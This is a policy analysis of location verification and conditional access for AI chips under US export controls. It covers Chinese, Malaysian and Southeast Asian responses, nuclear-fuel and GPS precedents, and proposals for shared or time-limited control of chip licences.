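Beijing's silence about tracking does not show that it accepts the practice. The November rule is about licences, so officials talked about those. The Senate package's bans would also harm China more than its location checks, most of which would apply to chips in other countries. Still, if Beijing's main worry in 2025 had been what a chip might transmit, the Chip Security Act's progress would have been an obvious occasion for its embassy to repeat that worry.

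### Other reasons to refuse American chips

Apart from any concern about backdoors, Beijing has at least two reasons to discourage the use of American chips. It wants Chinese chipmakers to have customers, and it does not want its AI industry to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, a 2025 article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the government as wary of American control over its supply of high-end GPUs.

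American officials strengthened both reasons in the weeks before the summons. According to Geopolitechs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the H20 was not an advanced chip and that selling it could help limit Huawei's growth in China. Doubts about the chip then rose sharply in China. After that, Chinese officials would have had good reason to steer companies away from the H20 even if they had never heard of location verification.

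The timing fits either explanation. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, but the CAC waited until the end of July to raise its security complaint, soon after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume. The complaint may have been a pretext for protecting Huawei, or the CAC may have seen no urgency while Nvidia could not ship the chips.

The pattern of purchases is more informative. Beijing warned companies most strongly against using the H20 for government and security work, as a government afraid of spying or sabotage would. But such a government might not have let several large internet companies each obtain about 10,000 of the more powerful H200s in 2026, while a reported 600,000 waited in Hong Kong. If every H200 contained a dangerous backdoor, the chips Beijing let in would be as compromised as those it held back. Officials seem to have been rationing the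 chips, which suggests that they worried more about China relying on too many of them than about spying or sabotage.

That does not rule out a fear of remote shutdown. A government afraid of a kill switch would also limit the total, because losing 10,000 chips would be a nuisance, while losing 600,000 might cripple a large part of the industry. The fear of a kill switch is closely related to the fear of an export ban, since either would let Washington take away computing power that Chinese companies have come to need. The evidence is not enough to distinguish these fears from each other or from the wish to help Huawei, because buying Chinese chips serves all three purposes.

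Chinese companies appear to have been much less worried than their government. They kept buying Nvidia's licensed chips in 2026, and they wanted the ones in Hong Kong as well. Companies competing to train better models may care more about getting enough chips now than about the risk that those chips could be shut down years later.

### Malaysia asks for a list

Southeast Asian governments have had to respond to the licence requirement that BIS imposed in November 2026. Malaysia has the most at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply within days. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that his ministry planned to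 notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington formally explained its requirements.

On 1 December Johari complained to parliament about having too little information. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the rules because they lacked proper records of who was buying the chips. Johari said Malaysia had asked the United States to "give us a list" of importers. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) states that the list would let Malaysia track shipments in a public registry, and that the government has ordered data centres not to host, lease capacity to or do business with Megaspeed and its blacklisted affiliates.

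Malaysia's concern is nearly the opposite of China's. Malaysia wants to do some of the checking itself, but Nvidia and the US government may know more about the chips in Malaysian buildings than Malaysian customs officers do. A location system that reported only to Nvidia or BIS would leave that imbalance in place. Sharing the results with Malaysia would have few drawbacks for Washington, although American officials might worry about leaks.

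Malaysia has also set limits. On the day of Johari's remarks, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that the government would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. But he would not agree to terms that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). The condition concerns manufacturing, so it is only indirect evidence about tracking. Anwar said he accepted it because Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. His reason concerns bargaining power and implies little about whether Malaysia trusts the United States.

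The neighbours were also cooperative, to varying degrees. A Singaporean spokesperson said the country did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country did not want to be a transshipment hub and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect investment.

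Indonesia had already gone further in practice when its officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026, as part of an inquiry that the FBI had requested. They found server racks with no GPUs in them, which suggested that nobody had ever installed the chips there. This physical inspection did not require location verification on the chips.

Companies mainly want to know what the rules require. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for guidance and support for Malaysian companies facing the licences. Serene Nah, Asia-Pacific head of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, told an audience in Singapore that "it's still an interim rule". In the Gulf, G42 and Humain accepted strict but largely unpublished reporting requirements in return for chips.

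These governments were responding to a rule about licences, so their responses do not amount to an endorsement of location checks. A government that welcomes action against smugglers might still object to an American company keeping a permanent record of the country's data centres. But the conduct of several of these governments shows that they will accept a good deal of outside scrutiny when chips and investment depend on it.

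### Has tracking cost any sales?

The American chip industry predicts that compulsory tracking will drive customers away, while companies that sell location technology predict the reverse. Both predictions match the commercial interests of those making them. In a letter to congressional leaders, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis argued that better verification would bring higher sales, faster export approvals and larger contracts, and acknowledged that they would benefit themselves (Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), citing NBC). *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the wider dilemma of preventing misuse of American technology abroad without undermining the industry that produces it.

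The closest thing to a measured loss is the fall in Nvidia's H20 sales, which dropped by about 99% in two quarters. During that period, Chinese officials alleged that the chip could be tracked. But Nvidia had not added a location check to the H20, no law required one, and Beijing had other reasons to discourage purchases of the chip. The episode supports a narrower version of the industry's claim, that a proposal in Congress can give a foreign government a reason to refuse American chips, whether or not that reason is its real motive.

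Two other figures are limited evidence of how buyers see tracking. SemiAnalysis counted more than $12 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled after the November rule, but that followed new licence requirements and limits on Chinese customers, not tracking. By the end of November, owners had connected more than 100,000 GPUs to Fleet Intelligence, but the service is optional, so the total leaves out owners who objected to being monitored.

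The claim that tracking loses sales is still a prediction, though not an unreasonable one. Nvidia's new requirement could test it. The requirement covers GPU-rental companies in Germany and India as well as in Malaysia, but does not mention universities or ordinary companies. If tracking puts buyers off, orders from rental companies should fall relative to orders from those other customers. The comparison would be clearest in countries that do not face the new regional licence requirement, and among rental companies with few Chinese clients, because the other November restrictions would affect them less. On 4 December, Nvidia's requirement was less than a week old, too recent to show an effect on orders.

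### What buyers could use instead

Buyers who dislike tracking could not avoid it by switching to AMD, because the Chip Security Act would cover AMD's advanced chips too. Owners might keep older, untracked machines running for longer, since the Act would mostly exempt chips already abroad, but that would not help anyone trying to build a large new data centre.

The main alternative is Huawei, which still has much less to offer. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. China has plenty of electricity, but its computing capacity is limited because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips do less computing for the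 power they use.

Lower efficiency matters more to buyers who can't easily get more electricity. With a fixed power supply, a data centre would get half as much computing from chips that did half as much work for the same electricity. China can partly make up for this by building more power stations, but an operator in a crowded city with a limited grid connection cannot. Huawei's chips may therefore be a worse substitute in parts of Southeast Asia than in Inner Mongolia.

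China's government can also accept worse chips for the sake of independence and order its agencies to do the same, but a private cloud company in Kuala Lumpur has to compete with rivals that use Nvidia chips. If the company installs Fleet Intelligence today, that may be because no other supplier can sell it comparable chips, and it might refuse the same terms once Huawei has enough chips to export.

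## What do nuclear fuel and satellite navigation show about conditional access?

The United States has twice before shared a sensitive technology with much of the world while keeping some control over it. It sold nuclear fuel to countries that accepted inspection, and it let anyone use its Global Positioning System (GPS) but deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Both histories cover enough decades to show how buyers and users responded when the terms changed.

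### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear material give some of it to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful uses such as power and medicine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it became mainly an inspector. Countries that wanted reactors and fuel usually bought them directly from the United States or another supplier, under agreements that allowed inspections to check that the material was not going into weapons.

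The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this practice into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear power and committed its members to share technology for it. The five countries that had tested weapons before 1967 could keep them but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. India helped to negotiate the treaty but refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory, according to Congressional Digest's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation*.

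### Fuel for Tarapur

By then the American company General Electric was building two reactors for India at Tarapur, on the coast north of Bombay. The IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971) includes the 1963 agreement behind the project. Under that agreement, for 30 years the United States would sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed, up to a total of 14,500 kg of uranium-235, the part that sustains the reaction. India would use no other enriched uranium there, send monthly reports, and give American inspectors full access to the station. It could not use its own plants to extract plutonium from the spent fuel until both governments agreed that inspectors could keep track of the material.

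The agreement tied inspection to supply. India had a sentence added saying that it accepted safeguards on the equipment because all the fuel would be American. If India broke the safeguards, the United States could suspend the agreement and demand the equipment and fuel back, but no matching clause covered an American failure to deliver.

In 1971 the two governments suspended the American inspection rights and gave the job to the IAEA, as they had planned in 1963. The agency could not publish what it learned without the consent of the government concerned. It would also inspect any Tarapur plutonium that the United States acquired, so a small part of the inspections applied to the supplier too.

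### A test and a new law

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a Canadian research reactor, not from Tarapur. According to the U.S. Senate hearing record *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), that reactor had most likely used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, but neither came with inspections. Four years before the test, the United States had warned India not to use American materials in any nuclear explosive.

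The United States responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2010) recounts. Congress then passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which became law in March 1978 and allowed a country without recognised nuclear weapons to receive American fuel only if it opened all its peaceful nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection, including those built without American help. Existing customers had two years to comply. India already accepted inspection at Tarapur and other sites with foreign material, but said it would open the rest only when every other country, including the nuclear powers, did the same.

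Congress had therefore added a major condition almost halfway through a 30-year agreement. Fuel was already arriving late. Prime Minister Morarji Desai told India's lower house that month that 7.6 tonnes due in September 1977 had still not come and that Tarapur was producing less power as a result (Lok Sabha, *Reported Decision of United States to Put off Release of Enriched Uranium*, 1978). One member, Vasant Sathe, argued that the delay had already freed India to buy fuel elsewhere. Desai disagreed, because the Americans had not refused to deliver, but he said he would not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty to speed things up "even if Tarapur has to close."

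An American exporter applied in September 1978 and August 1979 to ship two more years' worth of fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took until May 1980 to decide that it could not license either shipment under the new law. President Jimmy Carter overruled it in June. The House of Representatives voted to block him, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let the shipments go ahead.

The United States supplied little fuel after that. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over, and French fuel arrived in May 1983, ten years before the agreement was due to expire. Business India (1993) reported that an American embargo on spare parts had led India to cut the rated output of each reactor by almost a quarter, from 210 to 160 megawatts.

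### Who broke faith?

Many American legislators thought India had. Senator John Glenn said India had ignored the warning about explosives and had made no discernible progress towards full inspection during the two-year grace period. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, told senators that India was using the more than 1,000 kg of plutonium in Tarapur's spent fuel as "a kind of hostage", and he thought "blackmail" was not too strong a word. India's position was that it could do what it liked with the plutonium if the fuel stopped coming.

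India answered that it had kept the Tarapur agreement and the Americans had not. Warren Christopher, the US deputy secretary of state, testified that India had met its other obligations under the agreement, although Senator Abraham Ribicoff complained that it had not fully cooperated with international inspectors. Christopher also admitted that the American bureaucracy had caused much of the delay. He said that if India claimed the United States had broken the agreement, "it would not be an insubstantial claim". Desai had conceded in parliament in 1978 that the difficulties arose from India's explosion, though he did not think this justified the American response.

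The United States focused on India's promise to use the heavy water peacefully, while India focused on the American promise to supply fuel. India had the better case on the fuel agreement, because the terms did not include inspection of every Indian facility. But after 1974, the United States had good reason to doubt India's definition of "peaceful".

The history suggests that conditions added after a sale damage trust more than conditions agreed beforehand, but one case cannot prove it. India objected to what the new condition required as well as to its timing. If the United States had demanded full inspection in 1963, India would probably have refused, and the United States might have lost the sale of the Tarapur reactors, but it would not have broken a promise.

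The US remote-access rule of November 2026 raises a similar problem because it applies to data centres that bought their chips under earlier terms. Congress gave nuclear customers two years to adjust, while BIS gave these data centres 90 days. The June draft of the Chip Security Act would largely avoid this problem by exempting most chips already abroad.

### Did the cut-off make India seek independence?

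India wanted nuclear independence long before the dispute. The World Nuclear Association's *India, China & NPT* dates the first outline of India's three-stage nuclear plan to 1954. The plan began with reactors that run on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment, and would eventually use the country's own thorium. Desai told parliament that none of India's other nuclear power stations needed enriched uranium, so Tarapur was an exception to the plan.

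The loss of American fuel probably strengthened a policy that India already had. The US State Department had warned in 1980 that a cut-off would encourage Indians who wanted a fuel industry free of outside suppliers and inspectors.

The United States eventually reversed its policy. In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised to work towards full civil nuclear cooperation with India, although India had tested weapons again in 1998 and still had not signed the treaty. Almost thirty years after the first late shipment, India still wanted protection against interruptions in supply, and in the agreement that followed the United States promised to support an Indian reserve of nuclear fuel.

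International inspection outlasted American supply. When the Tarapur agreement expired in 1993, India made a new arrangement with the IAEA to keep the material there under inspection. It might have been less willing to keep admitting American officials after the United States had stopped delivering fuel. But replacing the supplier with an international inspector did not settle the main dispute, because India also cared about how much it had to open to inspection. The inspections it refused in 1980 would have been the IAEA's too.

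### The fuel bank

In 2019 the IAEA took delivery of its own fuel reserve, something like the store Eisenhower had proposed 66 years earlier. Governments and a private foundation gave about $150 million to set it up in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which is enough to fill the core of one large modern reactor and, by weight, about four and a half times what Tarapur's operators wanted each year.

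The bank is a last resort for a country that loses its supply for political reasons and cannot replace it on the market or from another government. To use it, the country must:

- have an agreement that puts all its peaceful nuclear material under IAEA inspection;
- have a clean record, with no sign that it has diverted material and no open dispute about its inspections before the agency's board; and
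- pay the market price.

The IAEA's director general decides whether the country qualifies. The country does not have to give up its right to enrich uranium. But the bank supplies uranium, not finished fuel rods, so the country must still find a company willing to make the rods.

The fuel bank protects a country that follows the rules from a supplier that changes its mind. It would not have helped India in 1980, because India rejected the inspections that the bank requires. A similar guarantee for chips would reassure a Malaysian company that accepted every check but feared a sudden American ban. It would not help a buyer that considered the checks unfair.

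### The blurred signal

The US military built GPS and let civilians around the world use it, but kept the best accuracy for itself. GPS receivers rely on the exact timing of satellite signals, so the military added timing errors to the civilian signal, a practice called Selective Availability. The errors reduced the accuracy of civilian receivers from 10 metres or better to about 100 metres, Lopez reported on the aviation site FlightGlobal.

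Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, ended the degradation of civilian GPS signals from midnight on 1 May 2000. He said this would benefit transport safety, science and business. His officials expected minimal harm to national security, partly because the military had shown it could deny GPS signals in a particular region when necessary. The United States therefore gave up a constant restriction on all civilian users but kept the ability to restrict access regionally in a crisis.

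At first, users had only President Clinton's word that the errors would not return. In September 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the ability to introduce them. *Selective Availability*, a page on the US government's GPS website, says this would make Clinton's decision permanent and remove a source of uncertainty for civilian users. The first GPS III satellite did not launch until December 2018.

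For chips too, a promise not to use a control is a weaker assurance than hardware that lacks it. Removing a control from hardware can take many years.

### Why Europe built Galileo

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed a separate system while the blurring was still in place. Its paper *Galileo* (1999) gave several reasons. Europe would otherwise rely on a foreign system for the safety of its transport, and that system's owner might one day charge for the signal or change it. GPS also worked poorly in cities and the far north. The Commission expected satellite navigation to become a €40 billion world market by 2005 and wanted European companies to have a share of it. It estimated that Galileo would cost €2.2 billion to €2.9 billion.

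The Commission had first looked into sharing GPS. In three rounds of talks in 1998, American officials said that if Europe accepted GPS as the global standard, they would consider ending the blurring, stating their intention to keep the signal free, and giving notice before any withdrawal. The offer dealt with most of the practical complaints, but the officials refused to share control, mainly for military reasons.

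The Commission wanted Europe to decide when to deny access to satellite navigation. It did not object to denial itself, and its own plan required a way to keep enemy forces from using Galileo in a war.

European governments disagreed about how much this mattered. Drawing on interviews with officials, Lembke found in *The Politics of Galileo* (2001) that France, Italy and Spain stressed strategic independence, while Germany, the Netherlands and Britain made a more commercial case and wanted private investors to commit early. Lembke also quotes an argument from a 1995 report for Congress and the Pentagon that wide acceptance of GPS would slow the development of rival systems. So European officials had some reason to suspect that the free signal served American commercial and military interests.

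Later in 2000, after the blurring had ended, the Commission still called a separate set of satellites "a prerequisite for the EU's independence", according to CORDIS's *Galileo project set to continue*. This is rough evidence that poor accuracy was not the main reason for Galileo, since the better signal should otherwise have made the case for it much weaker. Governments delayed a firm commitment that December, but Lembke attributes this to questions about funding, security and management, not to the better signal.

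American pressure may even have helped Galileo. On 1 December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, warned European defence ministers in a letter that Galileo could interfere with NATO operations, according to AFP's *US Warns EU About Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001). Six days later, six countries opposed releasing €450 million for the next phase, Dombey (2001) reported in the Financial Times. French president Jacques Chirac then warned that Europe risked becoming a "vassal" in space, according to Agence Europe (2001). European ministers approved the money in March 2002. The sequence suggests the letter gave Galileo's supporters a useful argument, but governments were also bargaining over costs and contracts.

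The Commission's transport officials were using that argument by January 2002. In a note reprinted by Times Higher Education as *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), they predicted that without Galileo, Europe would lose its "autonomy in defence" within 20 to 30 years. They also complained that an American company would sell the decoding chips for military receivers only as part of complete receivers, at 10 to 50 times the price. The officials were campaigning for funds, so they had reason to overstate the danger.

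Fear of being denied GPS was therefore one of several motives for Galileo, and probably a stronger one in Paris than in Berlin or London. In *Galileo*, Gleason (2009) sorts the motives into power, pride and profit, and notes that Europe put its system under civilian control, unlike the United States, Russia and China. Gleason asks whether civilian control reflected Europe's real priorities or was the only way to get governments to agree.

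Galileo began its first services in December 2016. Many phones now combine its signals with those of GPS, so Europe could have its own system without giving up the American one. But Europe continued with Galileo even after the United States stopped blurring the GPS signal and then chose satellites that could not blur it.

### BeiDou and the missing missiles

China's reasons for building its own system, BeiDou, are harder to establish because its military made the early decisions in private. In a 2016 white paper, the Chinese government said it had built BeiDou for national security and for economic and social development.

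China approved the BeiDou satellite navigation programme in 1994, two years before the incident often used to explain it. According to a retired Chinese officer who later spoke to a newspaper, China lost track of some of its missiles during tests near Taiwan in 1996 because the United States had interfered with GPS. Washington has not confirmed this. If it happened, it may have persuaded Chinese leaders to spend more on BeiDou or move faster.

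Fear of being denied GPS probably mattered more for China than for Europe. China was not an American ally and could expect the United States to restrict GPS in a war over Taiwan. No American promise about civilian accuracy would have removed that fear. China launched its first BeiDou satellites in 2000, the year the United States stopped blurring civilian GPS signals, and completed worldwide coverage in 2020.

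### Where the comparison with chips fails

A reactor needs regular deliveries of fuel. Tarapur's operators sought about 20 tonnes of uranium a year, so the United States could apply pressure by delaying a shipment. A chip can go on working after the seller cuts off the buyer, so the seller's main leverage is the buyer's wish for newer chips. If the chip needs a licence that expires, however, the seller could delay the renewal, much as the United States could delay fuel.

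Chips also age quickly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that today's chips will stop being useful for frontier AI in roughly three to four years. The Tarapur agreement had to last 30 years, through several changes of government in both countries, and the plutonium in the spent fuel will remain dangerous for many thousands of years. A promise about a chip has to last only as long as the chip is useful, which should make it easier to keep. But a buyer that wants to stay at the frontier must negotiate again every few years, and the terms may change each time.

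GPS is more like rented computing than a purchased chip, because the provider can change or withdraw the service at any time. But serving another GPS user costs the United States almost nothing, whereas a chip sold to one buyer is unavailable to others. Washington had good commercial reasons to let everyone use GPS, but it has less reason to be generous with chips while demand exceeds supply.

Alternatives to American nuclear fuel and satellite navigation were also easier to find than alternatives to Nvidia's chips are now. France replaced the United States as Tarapur's supplier within about a year of the agreement to switch. Europe could build its own satellite system for a few billion euros, though it took far longer than planned. No one can yet replace Nvidia on that scale, so buyers may accept terms for chips that they would have rejected for fuel.

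The largest difference between nuclear fuel and AI chips is what an inspector can learn from them. The uranium for Tarapur was about 2.7% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%. An inspector can measure the enrichment, weigh the material and compare it with the records. Chips have no equivalent measurement, because the same processor can do medical or military work. Even if China opened every data centre to international inspectors, as the 1978 law required India to open its nuclear facilities, the inspectors could count the chips but might not be able to tell what they were being used for.

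## What would keep a condition from becoming permanent control?

Location verification lets a buyer prove its good conduct to the seller. If a Malaysian cloud company answers a landmark server every day for three years, the United States gets more than 1,000 pieces of evidence that the company's chips have stayed where they should be. The company gets no evidence that the United States will keep selling to it. More accurate checks would not help, because the company's doubts are about future decisions in Washington.

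### Hold-up and commitment

Economists call part of this difficulty the hold-up problem. The economist Oliver Williamson pointed out that a buyer may have many suppliers to choose from before it signs a contract but few afterwards, because by then it has spent money that pays off only with one supplier. That supplier can then press for new terms. Suppose a company spends $40 million on software, cooling and training for a data centre, all of which would be useless without Nvidia's chips. It would accept new terms that cost it $30 million, because leaving Nvidia would cost it $40 million. A company that sees this coming will invest less or ask for protection first.

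The buyer could ask for a promise of continued supply, but this runs into the commitment problem. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that states can fail to reach a deal both would prefer to fighting, because one of them would later have reason to break it and nobody could enforce it. Shifts in power make this worse. American officials might sincerely promise in 2026 to keep supplying a careful buyer, but by 2029 they could be serving a new president and worrying about far more capable AI models. A foreign buyer would have little chance of getting a court to enforce the promise.

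Buyers also have a commitment problem, since they cannot easily convince a seller that they will never resell the chips. Location checks solve much of that problem, but they do not help with the seller's commitment problem.

A foreign buyer also depends on both Nvidia and the US government. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep reliable customers, but the government can overrule it. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) described the three chip measures in the defence bill as priorities for lawmakers who want to "starve China of AI chips". A Chinese company has little reason to expect that a clean record would protect its supply from those lawmakers.

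### What the risk costs a buyer

Suppose a chip would last five years, but each year there is a 10% chance that the seller cuts the buyer off and the chip stops working. Counting only the years that the chip completes, its expected working life is:

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ ≈ 3.7 years

That is 74% of the full five years. At the same price, the buyer should prefer a chip that nobody can take away, even if it does only 75% as much computing each year. The risk is smaller for a chip with a shorter life, and the buyer can expect to get 81% of the value of one that would last only three years.

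The result is very different if the seller can stop new deliveries but cannot interfere with installed chips, because the buyer then gets all five years from a chip it has paid for. The buyer still risks having to change suppliers, rewrite software and retrain staff. The chance of a cut-off at some point in the five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so if switching costs as much as a year's computing, the expected loss is 0.41 years of computing. That leaves 4.59 of the five years, or 92%, so an alternative would have to be nearly as good as Nvidia's chip to be worth choosing.

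The table shows how good a secure alternative must be, as a share of the American chip's value, before the buyer should prefer it. For a buyer whose chips the seller can disable, adding the same switching cost to the loss of the chips lowers that share from 74% to 66%.

| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Seller can disable installed chips | Seller can only stop deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 98% |
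| 10% | 66% | 92% |
| 30% | 22% | 83% |

Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch, so the right-hand column applies to today's buyers. Some of them might reasonably estimate the yearly risk at well above 10%, given how often the US government changed the terms for the H20 in 2025. With a licence that expires, the middle column would apply instead, where a 30% risk makes almost any alternative attractive.

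By the same arithmetic, if passing every check cut the yearly risk of losing deliveries from 10% to 2%, the buyer would gain about 0.31 years of computing per chip, worth roughly $1,600 at $25,000 a chip. The highest cost estimate for landmark servers was about $92 a year per chip for a fleet the size of Megaspeed's, or $460 over five years. A buyer could pay for the whole system and still come out ahead if compliance made its supply that much safer, but no rule yet provides for that.

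### Seven tests

A seller that means to relax its terms as evidence builds up and a seller that wants lasting control would both ask for location checks, and both would describe them as a way to expand trade. To tell them apart, a buyer should look for commitments that cost the second seller much more than the first:

- The seller fixes the terms before the sale, so that it cannot exploit what the buyer has since invested.
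- The seller publishes criteria for wider access, such as two years of successful checks in exchange for larger orders without a licence.
- The terms have an end date, or at least a review that can remove them. With an end date, the seller has to justify continuing the controls. Without one, the buyer has to argue for ending them.
- The buyer can appeal before it loses access, which matters most to an honest company whose slow internet connection keeps causing failed checks.
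- The chip has no disabling mechanism.
- The buyer can inspect the firmware, and so does not have to take that last assurance on trust.
- The seller accepts matching duties, such as delivering on time, paying compensation if it does not, or letting others check its own chips.

No single test is decisive. For example, a seller with good intentions might keep some firmware secret to hinder attackers. But a seller that failed nearly all the tests would be asking the buyer to rely on its goodwill.

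Here is how the June 2026 draft of the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's monitoring software compare:

| Test | Chip Security Act, June draft | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Terms fixed before sale | Mostly | Unclear, since Nvidia has not listed the chips it covers |
| Published criteria for wider access | No, only possible recommendations | None announced |
| End date or review | Reviews for five years, but no end date | None announced |
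| Appeal before losing access | No | None announced |
| No disabling mechanism | Neither required nor banned | Passes at present |
| Firmware the buyer can inspect | Not required | Partly: Nvidia planned to publish the code that runs on customers' machines |
| Matching duties on the seller | No | None announced |

The Act does best on fixing terms in advance. Under the U.S. House text, the Secretary of Commerce could require stronger mechanisms only "at the time the product is exported", re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so an owner that kept its chips could keep using them under the old terms. But if it wanted to sell them in 2031, the chips might first need a mechanism that did not exist when it bought them, which would lower their resale value.

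The reviews are less reassuring than they look, because the Secretary would have to ask what "enhancements" the checks need but not which checks a buyer with a clean record could do without. The Secretary would also have to assess every year, with no end date, how well foreign chips compete with American ones. The draft does create five opportunities to recommend easier exports, in the first report and each of the four later ones. Congress could turn these into a real path to wider access by requiring the Secretary to publish the standard a buyer must meet and to explain any refusal to a buyer that has met it.

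The draft tells the Secretary to consult companies in the supply chain, technical experts, universities and American agencies, but not foreign governments. A Malaysian data centre might qualify as part of the supply chain, but the Secretary would not have to consult the Malaysian government. The rules also would not apply to chips inside the United States, so American companies would not have to accept at home the checks their foreign competitors faced.

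For appeals, the draft could borrow from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) of how states could check one another's large AI projects. When results are unclear, they suggest first requesting clarification, then running a focused investigation, and only later imposing temporary pauses or partial penalties. An honest company would have several chances to explain a failed check before it lost anything.

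Fleet Intelligence passes the test on disabling because it can only report, but Nvidia could change that, by choice or because the government required it. Dille (2026) notes in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* that Nvidia announced its new requirements in the same week that its newly reinstated chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify before Congress. At the hearing, Faisal reports, Senator Jim Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier chip bill and now said it was in favour. Nvidia may be right to change course under political pressure, but its customers need more than a statement of current policy. A contract banning disabling mechanisms for the life of each chip would be better, though Nvidia would still have to obey a later American law.

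### Can the checks be mutual?

One way to limit the seller's control is to share it, and landmark servers are the easiest part to share. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chipmakers run them, and warn that an adversary who controls a landmark can falsify its timings. A seller could do this to fake a failure, or a buyer's government to fake a pass. If the United States, Malaysia and a neutral body each ran landmarks near Kuala Lumpur, and a chip passed when two of the three confirmed its location, neither government could fake a result alone.

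Malaysia could run ten landmark servers for $20,000 to $65,000 a year at 2024 prices and get some of the records it has been asking Washington for. But Nvidia would have to cooperate, because it writes the firmware that responds to the servers and certifies the key that identifies each chip. Sharing the servers also wouldn't prevent the United States from ending chip sales.

Whoever approves the firmware has much more power than whoever runs the landmarks. Baker and colleagues note that the chipmaker normally approves it, and that revoking the maker's keys may allow this authority to be transferred to another party. Transferring it to the US government would leave a foreign buyer no better off. A neutral body would be more reassuring, but it would need enough expertise to spot a malicious update and would have to approve urgent security fixes quickly.

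Baker and colleagues also describe an arrangement for expiring licences in which the seller could see the licences but could not refuse them, and so could not switch off the buyer's chips. Some of the buyer's own chips would approve licences for the rest, while the seller monitored every message to and from those approving chips. If the buyer licensed 12,000 chips after declaring 10,000, the seller would know. The buyer could keep spare approving chips somewhere secure in case of sabotage. For this to work, the seller must be able to watch the approving chips closely enough that none can issue licences in secret.

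### Rules that need everyone's consent

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose sharing control further through FlexHEG, the proposed security system that would supervise an AI chip from inside a protective enclosure. The chips would accept new rules only when every member of a small group of major states or blocs had signed them, so the United States could not add a restriction on its own. Each update would expire after, say, three months, to prevent anyone from staying on old rules indefinitely.

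This creates a new hold-up problem, because any member could refuse to sign the next update and demand concessions as everyone's chips neared shutdown. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the current rules. With three members, two could still act together against the third. If one signature were enough to extend the rules, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly keep some of its own chips on the old ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest several technical remedies but leave the details to further research.

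They also consider ways to protect the owner directly. Under a "ratchet", rules could only become more permissive. A "baseline ruleset", which they compare to a bill of rights, would let a chip keep running small jobs after its approval had lapsed. They expect this to be very hard to build into early versions.

A licence could be valid with a signature from any one of several major states, so shutting down a buyer's chips would require all of them to refuse. If three states each had an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all three would refuse would be 0.1%. Real governments do not decide independently, so the true figure would be higher. This arrangement would also weaken the seller's control, because any one of the three could license a smuggled chip.

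Smaller countries would get less from joint consent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that these countries could act together as one signatory, which would give Malaysia a share of a vote. That is more than it has now, but the larger countries in its bloc might care little about its data centres.

All of this depends on hardware that rivals can trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each supply a security processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. That might raise the cost of the security system from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Inspectors could also test one device in 1,000. If a saboteur slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one, although they would still have to recognise the flaw.

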